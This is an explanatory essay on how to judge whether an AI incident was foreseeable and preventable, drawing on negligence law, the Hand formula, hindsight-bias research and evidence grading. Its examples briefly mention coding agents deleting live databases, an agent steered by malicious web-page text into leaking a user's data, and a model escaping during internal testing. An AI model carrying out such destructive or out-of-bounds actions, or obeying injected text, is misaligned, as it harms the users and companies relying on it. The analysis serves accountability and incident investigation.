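# Evidence standards for judging whether an AI failure was foreseeable and preventable

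## What must be shown to call an AI failure a skipped practice

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it, such as a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice or a coding agent deleting the records of the company that runs it. Afterwards, people usually want to know whether somebody should have prevented it. Critics often claim within hours that the developer, or the organisation using the system, skipped a precaution that the whole field knew about. They are sometimes right, but the harm alone cannot show this because it is compatible with two other explanations.

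An AI failure can receive one of three verdicts. The first is that nobody knew of the failure mode, meaning a recurring type of failure that the same concrete measure would detect or prevent each time. The second is that people knew of the failure mode but had no adequate fix. The third is that the responsible party had a known fix available but did not use it. A skipped practice is a precaution that was known and affordable before the incident, that the party did not take, and that would probably have prevented the incident.

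Each verdict will be right for some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems in public use can fail in ways that pre-release tests cannot predict, because users find unplanned uses and attackers find new methods. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, wants AI developers to answer for much more than they do now, but accepts that some harms are not preventable.

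A verdict also applies to only one party and one precaution, so a single incident can lead to several verdicts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser) that reads malicious text on a web page and, as a result, sends a user's private data to a stranger. Better screening of incoming text or blocking sites known to carry such text might have prevented this. If the developer was responsible for the screening and the company using the agent was responsible for the blocking, one of them may have skipped a practice while the other did nothing wrong.

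### Foreseeable and preventable

An incident is foreseeable if someone in the responsible party's position could have expected a failure of that kind. It is preventable if something the party could have done would have stopped it. An incident can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Every company that releases a chatbot can expect it to state some falsehoods, but no known method prevents them all. Conversely, suppose a hospital updates its scheduling software and the new version misreads a date format in a way nobody has seen before. The incident was preventable in a plain sense, because the hospital could have kept the old version, but nobody had a reason to do that on the day of the update.

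People often treat evidence that a failure was foreseeable as proof that it was preventable, or the reverse. A ten-year-old paper describing a weakness can be evidence that the failure was foreseeable, but it doesn't establish whether anyone could have fixed it. If the company ships a patch the morning after the incident, that suggests a fix is possible now, but there may have been no reason to write it a week earlier.

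### Four tests and a causation requirement

The documentation test is met if someone had described the failure mode before the incident and the responsible party knew of that description or should have. The best evidence is a dated document from the party's own files, such as a risk assessment or a bug report that someone answered. Manufacturers' internal risk assessments are routinely used as such evidence in product-liability cases, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing legal fault for AI systems. A regulator's notice to the industry or a widely reported earlier incident is nearly as good. An obscure paper that became well known only after the harm is much weaker evidence, as is an expert's later recollection of having foreseen it.

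How much a party should have known depends on who it is. A leading AI developer ought to follow the research literature on its own kind of system. A dental office that uses a chatbot to answer patients has no such duty, though it ought to read the supplier's warnings. The relevant date is the last moment the party could still have acted, which for a design choice can be months before the harm.

The "should have known" standard exists because a developer that never looks for failures can truthfully say it didn't know about them. Rane argues that what anyone can foresee about an AI system depends largely on how diligently its creators test it, and that creators currently have little incentive to be diligent. Rane would therefore have courts determine whether the tests covered a representative sample of real uses and whether anyone removed unfavorable results.

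Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that the unpredictability of modern AI is itself a design choice, because developers could build simpler and more transparent models, such as decision trees, but choose opaque ones for their better performance. If so, "nobody could have predicted it" is a poor excuse for developers, since they made prediction hard. The argument weakens the verdict that nobody knew, since it shows that the developer accepted a risk of surprises. It does less to show that the developer skipped a practice, because the precaution it points to is building a different and less capable kind of system. Whether it was reasonable to demand that depends on what developers and users would have had to give up.

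The affordability test is whether an effective mitigation existed whose burden, including money, delay and lost function, was reasonable at the time. It is strong evidence that comparable organisations already used the measure, or that the party itself used it on another product. A quick repair after the incident is often misleading evidence, because fixing one fault that has just appeared takes far less work than searching beforehand for every possible fault. A company's wealth doesn't settle the matter either, because some burdens aren't financial. A filter that stops all harmful requests along with a fifth of the legitimate ones may cost little and still ruin the product. Withdrawing the system is always an option, but it means losing everything the system does, which is a reasonable burden when a trivial product has a lethal fault.

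Medicine similarly judges care by the standard of its time. The Dutch study *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients* counted an injury from care as potentially preventable when the care fell below the current level expected of the professional or the hospital. But common practice cannot be the only standard, because a whole industry may be careless. Abungu notes that many courts have found that an industry's custom fell short of the care the law requires.

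The detection test is whether a check existed at the time that would have caught the problem in this system. Meeting it requires a result showing that the check found the fault when run on this version or a close relative. A rerun after the incident can serve if the investigators use the check as it stood beforehand. The existence of a tool called a safety evaluation is weak evidence, and a test written after the incident by people who already know the fault is even weaker. The lack of a monitor does not establish that one would have helped, since Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It also matters who could have run the check, because a customer who reaches a model only through a web interface cannot inspect its internals.

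A failure meets the internal-signal test if people or monitors inside the organisation detected the problem beforehand and the response was inadequate. A dated message is strong evidence if it names the problem, reached someone with the power to act, and has a traceable reply. A general worry voiced at a meeting is weak evidence, as is a single alert among thousands.

The last requirement is to show causation, meaning that the missing precaution would probably have prevented this incident. Transport investigators already use a version of this test. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's glossary, *Investigation report terminology*, defines a contributing factor as one without which the occurrence would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious. Investigators must establish that the factor existed and that it had an influence. "Probable" means a likelihood of 66%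 or more, which is stricter than the civil courts' balance of probabilities but looser than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Showing that a precaution was missing and that harm followed falls well short of showing that the precaution would have prevented the harm. Suppose a filter stops 30% of a certain kind of attack. A company may be foolish to go without it, yet any given attack that succeeded without the filter would probably have succeeded with it too. The organisation usually holds the evidence that can settle causation. Ezell and colleagues list activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools an agent used. Public incident databases seldom include such material.

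### Which parts the verdict needs

Documentation, affordability and causation must all be shown, and the verdict differs depending on which is missing. If nobody had described the failure mode where the party should have seen it, the verdict for this party is that nobody knew. If the description existed but every effective mitigation cost too much, the verdict is that there was no adequate fix. If the party skipped a known and affordable precaution but the harm would have happened anyway, the party was careless, but this did not cause the incident. The ATSB labels such cases "other factor that increased risk", but it also uses that label when the evidence is too thin to decide, so the label alone is not grounds for clearing anybody.

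Some precautions work without detecting a fault, so it is not always necessary to show that the fault could have been detected. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete records from it, whether or not a test would have revealed a tendency to delete. Showing that a test would have revealed the fault still helps, because it makes "should have known" easier to establish. If the precaution in dispute is itself a check, detection is part of causation, because a check that would have missed the fault would not have prevented the failure.

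An ignored internal warning mainly adds blame, because it shows that the organisation knew about the risk, which most people rightly regard as worse than failing to know when it should have. Requiring one for the verdict would reward organisations that avoid looking for problems, since they would have no warnings on file. However, if an employee had described the failure mode in a memo and no outsider had described it, the memo can satisfy the documentation test.

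### How much detail belongs in the description

All of this assumes that one can tell whether an earlier report describes the same failure. The answer depends on how specifically the failure is described. Every AI incident was foreseeable under a description as broad as "AI systems make mistakes," but none was under one that includes the wording of the request and the name of the file, because that exact chain of events had never occurred before.

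Negligence law has long faced this problem. *Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) recounts the twentieth-century legal scholar Clarence Morris's observation that a court calls an accident unforeseeable when it adopts a detailed description of the facts, and foreseeable when it adopts a general one. Morris found no authoritative guide to choosing between them. One of the paper's examples is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a New York decision of 1928. Railway staff helped a passenger carrying a package onto a moving train, the package turned out to hold fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman at the other end of the platform. Hardly anyone would have foreseen that sequence of events, but anyone could have foreseen that careless railway staff might injure people on a platform. Both descriptions are true, and the majority and dissenting judges each picked the one that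 fitted his conclusion.

The Oregon Court of Appeals (2021) decided a more recent case in which installers had mounted a metal cabinet at shin height instead of nine feet up. Someone walked into it and suffered a head injury. The trial court thought a head injury was unforeseeable from a cabinet so low. Taaffe explains in a law-firm note that the appeals court required a much broader description of the harm, under which the injury could be foreseeable.

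The same two approaches appear in arguments about AI. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to emphasise the particular chain of events. Rane describes the risk generally in an earlier paper, *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), arguing that if models of a certain kind are known to behave unexpectedly, erratic behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk, however strange its form. That may justify making developers pay compensation, but it is too general to identify a skipped practice, because a risk of erratic behaviour does not point to any particular precaution, except perhaps not releasing the system. Looking for "prior similar incidents" does not solve this by itself, because, as Witt and Savige observe, somebody still has to decide what counts as similar.

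One way to set the level of specificity comes from Li, Hays and colleagues (2026). *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* sought to estimate how likely a system is to fail in a way its testers have not yet seen, which required a rule for when a failure is new. The researchers had a language model sort the failures of coding agents, with instructions to put two incidents in the same failure mode if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. Advice such as "be more careful" does not count as a mechanism. A companion set of instructions gives three conditions for a real mitigation. It must name a definite check or gate, it must be described well enough that two engineers who read only the description would build things that work alike, and it must be possible to state what evidence would show that somebody had applied or skipped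 it.

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent asked to tidy up a project deletes a company's live customer database. A year earlier, another firm had reported that its agent, a different model with a different task, wiped a set of backups. The earlier report counts as documentation because a rule that no agent may delete stored data until a human confirms the command would have prevented both failures. A report of an agent that invented a sales figure does not count, because that rule would not have prevented the error.

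The test is useful because an accuser must first name the precaution that was skipped. The accuser must then show that this same precaution was documented, was affordable and would have prevented the failure. The accuser therefore can't use a broad description of the failure to prove it was foreseeable and a narrow one to prove it was preventable.

The test still leaves some room for choice. From the same set of coding sessions, Li and colleagues obtained 538 categories of failure when they grouped written descriptions by similarity, and 451 when they had a language model group them by shared mitigation. The set contained 738 failed sessions, so either method leaves fewer than two failures per category on average, and categories that narrow would make many incidents look new. The test also accepts some mitigations that are far too broad. "Switch the system off" is definite, easy to verify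 and would prevent every incident, and in most cases only the affordability test rules it out. A mitigation can also be too narrow, if someone designs it afterwards to fit the incident exactly. To guard against this, the test should require that the mitigation, or something close to it, was in use or in print before the harm.

The instructions contain another rule worth borrowing. The model was not to fault an agent for omitting an action unless the record showed that the action was available and reasonably called for. A poor outcome alone was not enough. Of 993 sessions that an earlier rating had marked as failures, the model found no supportable failure in 255, about a quarter. The rule also treats a user's later complaint as evidence that the omitted action had been available. That is sensible for labelling coding sessions but not for assigning blame, because there are always complaints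 after a serious incident and counting them as evidence would support every accusation.

### What an ignored alert proves

The discovery that someone dismissed a warning can badly damage an organisation, but how much the warning proves depends on numbers that news reports rarely give. Suppose a company runs an AI agent many times a day and one run in 1,000 is dangerous. A monitor raises an alert in 90% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones. An engineer sees an alert and lets the run continue, and harm follows.

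The monitor sounds excellent. But harmless runs are so much more common that even a 1% error rate among them produces most of the alerts. In 100,000 runs the figures come out like this:

| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Runs with one alert | 90 | 999 | about 8% |
| Runs with a second, independent alert as well | 81 | about 10 | about 89% |

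An alert is 90 times as likely in a dangerous run as in a harmless one, so each alert multiplies the odds of danger by 90. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 11 after one alert, and reach about 8 to 1 after two. The second increase assumes the monitors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from the first doesn't make one from the second more likely. If two rules react to the same odd line in a log, their alerts provide evidence closer to that of one alert than two.

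So an engineer who dismissed a single alert at this company would have been right eleven times out of twelve, but that alone doesn't excuse the decision, because an 8% chance of disaster can be a very good reason to act. Roughly, a response is justified if the harm it would avert is more than twelve times as large as the effort and disruption it involves. Spending five minutes looking at the run is easily justified when a customer's data could be lost, while shutting down the whole service might not be. After two independent alerts, the harm need only be slightly larger than the effort and disruption, and carrying on becomes very hard to defend.

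Anyone judging the engineer should therefore find out how many similar alerts had led to nothing. An investigator who works backwards from the harm sees the one alert that was right and none of the 999 that were wrong. This feeds hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. Management may also be at fault. Sidhu and colleagues observe that high alert volumes put a heavy burden on the people who must sort them. If an independent second check took few resources, running it on the 1,089 flagged runs would have left the engineer with about 91 serious ones, and the skipped practice may have been management's failure to provide that check. Similar reasoning applies to warnings from people. An objection from a colleague who objects to every release is less informative than one from a colleague who has objected only once, and two people who reached the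 same worry separately provide more evidence than two who discussed it first.

### Five grades of evidence

Evidence on each test comes in very different states, from an official finding to a rumour. Five grades keep them apart:

- Shown: an official finding, a contemporary document, tested evidence in court or the responsible party's own admission settles the point.
- Supported: evidence that does not depend on the accuser's word makes the point more likely than not, though some inference remains.
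- Alleged: a litigant, critic or unnamed source asserts it, and nothing independent backs the assertion up.
- Unknown: the public record, meaning everything an outsider can read about the incident, does not settle it either way.
- Contradicted: the better evidence points the other way.

A post-mortem is a company's own written account of what went wrong. Admissions in it that go against the company's interest normally count as shown, but claims in the company's defence count only as alleged until something else confirms them.

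Doctors have long graded whether injuries from treatment were preventable, and their experience is a reason to sort claims by the kind of evidence behind them instead of by how convinced the reviewer is. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting such studies, reproduces a six-point scale that runs from virtually no evidence of preventability to virtually certain evidence, with a dividing line at 50/50. Reviewers do not apply such scales very consistently. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a study of patients who died in hospital, repeated reviews agreed well on whether care had caused an injury but only fairly on whether the injury was preventable. In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, clinicians separated preventable from non-preventable drug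 injuries with an agreement of 0.53 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to between 0.30 and 0.40 when they had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable. The study's three rating methods gave nearly identical results, so the choice of method explains little of the disagreement. Two readers are more likely to agree on whether a claim rests on a court exhibit or a press release than on how preventable a failure was.

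A verdict that a practice was skipped is only as strong as the weakest of its three necessary parts: that the practice was documented, that it was affordable, and that it would have prevented the incident. If the first two are shown but the third is unknown, the verdict is unproven, however bad the omission looks. A verdict that nobody knew rests on a search that found nothing, so one old email showing that someone did know can overturn it.

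## How courts judge foreseeability, and how hindsight distorts the judgement

American courts have been deciding for more than a century whether somebody should have foreseen and prevented an accident. Most of these decisions come under the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is what a careful party would have done with the knowledge available at the time. Judges have worked out answers to several problems that also arise with AI, such as how much weight to give an industry's usual practices and how to treat repairs made after an accident. They have been less successful at preventing knowledge of the outcome from influencing the judgement.

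### Where foreseeability enters a negligence case

The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused them harm. Causation has two parts, factual and proximate. Factual causation means that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach, and the same test applies to a skipped practice. Proximate cause limits liability to harms reasonably close to the risk that the defendant took, because the consequences of almost any act go on indefinitely.

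Foreseeability comes up in three elements of a negligence claim, as Abungu explains. The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and in most states asks whether harm to someone like the plaintiff was foreseeable. Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped that question at the duty stage because they regard it as a factual one for the jury. To decide whether the defendant breached the duty, the jury considers how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. For proximate cause, it considers whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk. A claim can fail at this stage because nobody could have foreseen the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim.

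Breach is the legal concept closest to a skipped practice, and it depends on the risk the defendant created, not on the damage that followed. Abungu takes an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other hits a parked car, killing two teenagers. They were equally negligent, though only one will have to pay for two deaths. Likewise, if two companies release the same untested agent and only one has an accident, both were careless. A company that took every reasonable precaution was not careless, even if it still had a terrible accident.

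A developer that skipped a practice can still win in court, because a negligence claim also requires that the developer owed the victim a legal duty. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. The customer would probably lose, because existing negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A dismissed lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that a company behaved well, unless the court reached the question of breach.

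### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads in Virginia, towing coal barges north. A storm broke on 9 March, and two of the barges sank. The owners of the coal sued. According to the trial court's opinion in *New England Coal and Coke Co v Northern Barge Corp*, they argued, among other things, that the tugs were unseaworthy (unfit for the voyage) because they had no working radios to pick up the forecasts of bad weather broadcast on 8 March. The tugs' owner replied that the weather and the barometer gave no cause for alarm until the tows were far past the Delaware breakwater, where they could have sheltered.

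A captain with only the sky and a barometer may well have been unable to foresee the storm. But LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*, a case summary for law students, names four other tugs that had left at the same time and took shelter behind the breakwater on the evening of 8 March, partly because of the radio reports.

In *The Tj Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the tug owner's best defence, which was that few tug companies supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand found that only one line equipped its tugs with radios, while the others relied on whatever sets their crews owned. The crews' sets on these two tugs were out of order. An adequate set cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and was an obvious protection. Common practice is usually prudent, Hand wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device (quoted in Whitney).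 Later judges still quote the opinion for the principle that some precautions are so important that no one may omit them, even if everyone does.

The evidence on causation was unusually good. According to a casebook summary of the Second Circuit decision, the coal owners offered testimony that the captains would have turned back if they had heard the forecasts. Such testimony is easy to give afterwards, but the four tugs that heard the forecasts did take shelter, which supports it. AI incidents rarely come with such a comparison group. The nearest equivalent would be several companies running the same model on the same task, some with the disputed safeguard and some without.

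The case did not make custom irrelevant, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. A practice that one competitor has adopted is good evidence that others could have adopted it too, which is why the one line with radios helped the coal owners. The radio was also a finished product that anyone could buy. Hand's reasoning gives much less support to a critic who faults a developer for ignoring a technique that existed only in a research paper, or one whose effectiveness nobody had measured.

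### Weighing the burden against the risk

Hand put the comparison into algebra fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge in New York Harbor had broken loose while its attendant was ashore. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Had the attendant been aboard, he could have called for help and nearby tugs could have pumped the barge out. Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept him there. He considered three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

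B < P × L.

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and breakaways were a known danger, so Hand concluded that the attendant should have been aboard during working hours.

The burden of a precaution should be compared with the reduction in expected loss it brings, not with the whole expected loss, P × L. Suppose an AI company faces a 0.5% chance each year of an accident costing $20 million, so P × L is $100,000 a year. The formula seems to require a monitoring system that costs $80,000 a year, since this is less than $100,000. But if the system cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.2%, it prevents 0.3% of $20 million, or $60,000 of expected loss a year, which is less than it costs.

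The company might still have to take a cheaper measure. A confirmation step that costs $20,000 a year and lowers the risk to 0.3% prevents $40,000 of expected loss, so the company would be negligent to omit it, though not to omit the monitor. An accuser has to name a precaution partly because the formula cannot be applied to a general complaint that the company should have done more.

L must include harm to everyone, not only the company's own losses, and B must include whatever the precaution takes away from users. Putting numbers on these is often guesswork, and juries seldom see the formula. They usually hear instructions about what a reasonable person would have done. Gregory Keating, a legal scholar whom Abungu discusses, objects to the formula on moral grounds. He argues that people should avert physical injury as far as they reasonably can, even past the point where the next dollar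 of safety saves less than a dollar of harm. On that view, the company above might owe its users the $80,000 monitor if the accident would kill someone.

### The dispute over AI developers

An AI developer can often say truthfully that nobody predicted what its system did. Abungu, Rane and Ramakrishnan all think this should not end the case, but they would change different parts of the law.

Abungu is mainly concerned with claims that fail before a jury hears them. Suppose a hospital's AI agent schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In some states, including New York, judges examine the particular facts before recognising a duty. The developer could argue that the error came from an odd interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer would have anticipated. If the judge agrees, no jury will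 consider how well the developer tested the agent. Abungu proposes that the judge ask only whether the injury belongs to a foreseeable category, namely personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing something its makers did not intend). Abungu's justification is that developers chose opaque designs. Juries would still examine the detailed facts when deciding breach and proximate cause.

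Keating and Dilan Esper have objected to taking foreseeability out of the duty stage, arguing that liability for unforeseeable harm produces no extra care because people cannot guard against harm they don't expect. Abungu answers that foreseeability would remain at the later stages, and that a broader duty might encourage general precautions such as more transparent models. Abungu also responds to the worry that the cost of lawsuits will discourage useful products, arguing that personal injuries by autonomous agents involve only a small subset of AI applications. That will become less true as companies give agents more work in hospitals, homes and vehicles.

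The proposal would help injured people get to a jury, but such a broad category does not identify the precaution the developer left out. When journalists report that a court found an AI harm foreseeable, the meaning of the finding depends on the stage at which the court made it. At the duty stage, it may mean only that agents sometimes hurt people.

Abungu also mentions cases in which judges shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's conduct had deprived the plaintiff of evidence. In one, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that its omission had not caused the deaths, since a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A company that keeps no record of what its AI agent does deprives injured people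 of evidence in much the same way.

Rane focuses more on what happens before an accident, and wants the law to give developers an incentive to look for failures, which they now lack. Rane would have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that it should not be used for decisions where it could do serious harm. Developers could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of their systems' behaviour, submitting to independent tests, letting outsiders check the data and code, and holding a new review whenever a model is used for a different purpose. Rane would not expect ordinary users to anticipate strange behaviour, and points to *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which the jury blamed a crash mostly on the driver but partly on Tesla.

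OpenAI publishes "system cards" with results from tests of how its models could go wrong, so Rane overstates the case in writing that the makers of the main closed AI systems do not publicly reveal any such tests. Ramakrishnan cites a card from February 2025 that reports on whether OpenAI's models could help novices make biological weapons. The incentive problem remains, because the company still chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish. The presumption against AI in dangerous settings is harder to defend. It starts from the harm the system might do and requires the developer to prove that the alternative is worse, even where the alternative is an overworked doctor who makes more mistakes.

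Ramakrishnan and Rane disagree about how liability affects testing. A developer that tests thoroughly produces dated documents describing its system's faults, which give a plaintiff strong evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Rane expects developers to test and publish more, but only once courts reward them for it. Both may be right, because Ramakrishnan's prediction is about current law and Rane's is about a change to it. Courts would have to reward the testing and not the decision to release, or a company could find a lethal fault, publish it and sell the product anyway.

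Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, against the many scholars who prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does, however careful it was. One reason is that negligence covers harms that product liability law may miss because nothing was sold, such as damage by a model that escapes during internal testing. Another is that negligence takes account of benefits to other people. Under strict liability, a developer that must pay for every misuse of a piece of code will block that code even when nearly everyone who asks for it has a good use for it.

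Another argument concerns disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. In the table below, the second-to-last column multiplies each regime's remaining risk by the full $200 billion, and the last column multiplies it by the $5 billion the developer has to lose.

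| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime, because moving up to it from the advanced one costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, though, a selfish developer would choose the basic regime, where its costs and expected losses total only $60 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages, and Ramakrishnan concludes that this gives developers a significant reason to adopt the two stronger regimes.

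On these figures, if courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million and comes out ahead. If they insist on the comprehensive regime, it would have to spend $200 million to avoid a total of $60 million, so it would do better to stay with the basic regime and risk being held liable. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability of any kind gives too little incentive to prevent harms on this scale. A developer already facing ruin may even take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' precautions before anything goes wrong.

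Ramakrishnan also proposes making breach easier to prove. If a model does something egregious, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the case could go to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This extends a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens through negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive likewise lets courts presume in some circumstances that a product was defective. Ramakrishnan argues that plaintiffs need this help partly because most people with the expertise to testify have ties to the leading AI companies.

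The inference is weaker for a product with a very large number of users. Suppose a careful developer's chatbot fails egregiously in one conversation in ten million, and a careless developer's in one in a million. Over a billion conversations, the careful developer will have about 100 such failures and the careless one about 1,000. Both will face lawsuits, and a single transcript does little to show whether the developer was careful. The failure rate would show this, but usually only the company knows it. Ramakrishnan's doctrine may still be a fair way to make companies produce that evidence, but for an outsider who has seen only the transcript, the inference is much weaker than the doctrine might suggest.

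Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, argues that negligence law cannot impose liability for failures that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the system at all can be negligent. That is correct in principle, but a plaintiff who argues this has to argue that the public should have gone without the system.

One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions for legislators comes close to the definition of a skipped practice. After certain catastrophes, a developer and its directors would face extra liability if the developer had left out a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and if the omission plausibly contributed to the harm. The coal owners in 1932 could have met that standard by pointing to the one tug line that supplied radios. However, the proposal does not mention cost, so a precaution that only one very cautious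 developer thought worthwhile would count against all its competitors.

### What knowing the outcome does to the estimate

Courts tell juries to judge the defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time. But jurors estimate P after learning that the accident happened, and a small error can reverse the verdict. In the invented example, the $80,000 monitor removed three-fifths of a 0.5% risk, which was not quite worth the money. If jurors put the original risk at 0.7% instead, the same three-fifths reduction is worth $84,000, and they would find the company negligent.

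The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this kind of error in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short account of fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the result, and told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. False reports of the other outcomes had a similar effect. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they could not. They also overestimated what others had been able to foresee.

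Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgements of legal liability in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Their participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. One group weighed the evidence as if at a hearing beforehand, and about 24% thought the precaution necessary. Another group weighed parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and about 57% found the city negligent for not having taken the precaution.

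That gap is probably larger than usual. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. An effect of that size would have raised Kamin and Rachlinski's 24% to a little under 40%. The bias itself is well established. *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 participants and found it again.

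An accident is evidence about risk, so it is reasonable to revise a risk estimate somewhat after one. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a river floods in 1% of years or in 10% of years, which gives an average of 5.5%. A flood is ten times as likely on the second hypothesis, so after seeing one in the year in question the investigator should favour that hypothesis by ten to one, and the estimate rises to about 9.2%. This is a better estimate of how dangerous the river is, but the city did not have that flood as evidence when it made its decision, so it is fair to judge the city by the 5.5% estimate. Similarly, a newly discovered weakness in an AI system may show that the system was more dangerous than anyone thought, without showing that anyone should have known this beforehand.

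Training as a judge does not remove the bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges and found that those who knew how an appeal had ended were more likely to say they would have predicted that result. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), the same researchers asked judges whether the police had had sufficient grounds for a search. Whether the search had turned up evidence of a crime made little difference to the rulings. One plausible reason is that the law on searches is detailed, so judges can compare the facts with earlier decisions instead of relying on an impression of how likely something seemed. If so, specific tests should also help people who judge AI incidents, though nobody has shown that they do.

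Warning people about hindsight does not seem to help much. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group instructions about its danger, and that group's verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the unwarned group. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had more success in 1977 by asking people to explain how events could have gone differently. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that asking people to think of many alternatives could make the bias worse, apparently because they struggled to come up with them and took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable.

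Hiding the outcome from the person who estimates the risk is more dependable. An investigator could give an outside engineer the company's risk register as it stood a month before the incident and ask which of its forty entries deserved funding. If the engineer, without knowing what happened, ranks the risk that caused the incident near the top, that is good evidence that the company should have done so too. This is harder after a famous incident, because most qualified engineers will have heard about it.

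### Why a later repair proves little

Companies usually fix something after an accident. American courts do not accept the fix as evidence of fault, though critics often treat it as an admission. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a measure the defendant took after an injury would have made that injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use the measure to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

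The rule has two justifications. First, a repair is not an admission of fault, since a careful company that has had a freak accident will also try to prevent another. In an English railway case of 1869, Baron Bramwell mocked the idea that people must have been foolish before just because they have since become wiser. Second, companies might put off repairs if plaintiffs could use them as evidence in court. This is less convincing for a product with many users, because a company that leaves a known fault in place will be in much greater trouble when the next person gets hurt.

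The plaintiff may still use a repair to show that a precaution was feasible if the company claims it was not. The rule also covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. Suppose a developer fixes its agent after the agent deletes one customer's data, but does not send the fix to a second customer, who loses data a month later. The second customer can use the fix as evidence. Many courts also admit a company's internal investigation of an accident because they consider finding the cause different from repairing it, so a jury may see a frank post-mortem.

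Journalists and other outsiders do not have to follow rules of evidence, but Bramwell's point applies to them too. What they can learn from a repair depends on what the company had to do to make it. If its engineers needed three months of new research, the repair is evidence that no fix was available before the accident. If they only switched on a confirmation step that the software had offered for a year, then a known and inexpensive precaution already existed, and the old release notes are enough to prove it.

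## The Uber self-driving car death of 2018: a full government investigation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and driving software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only after it.

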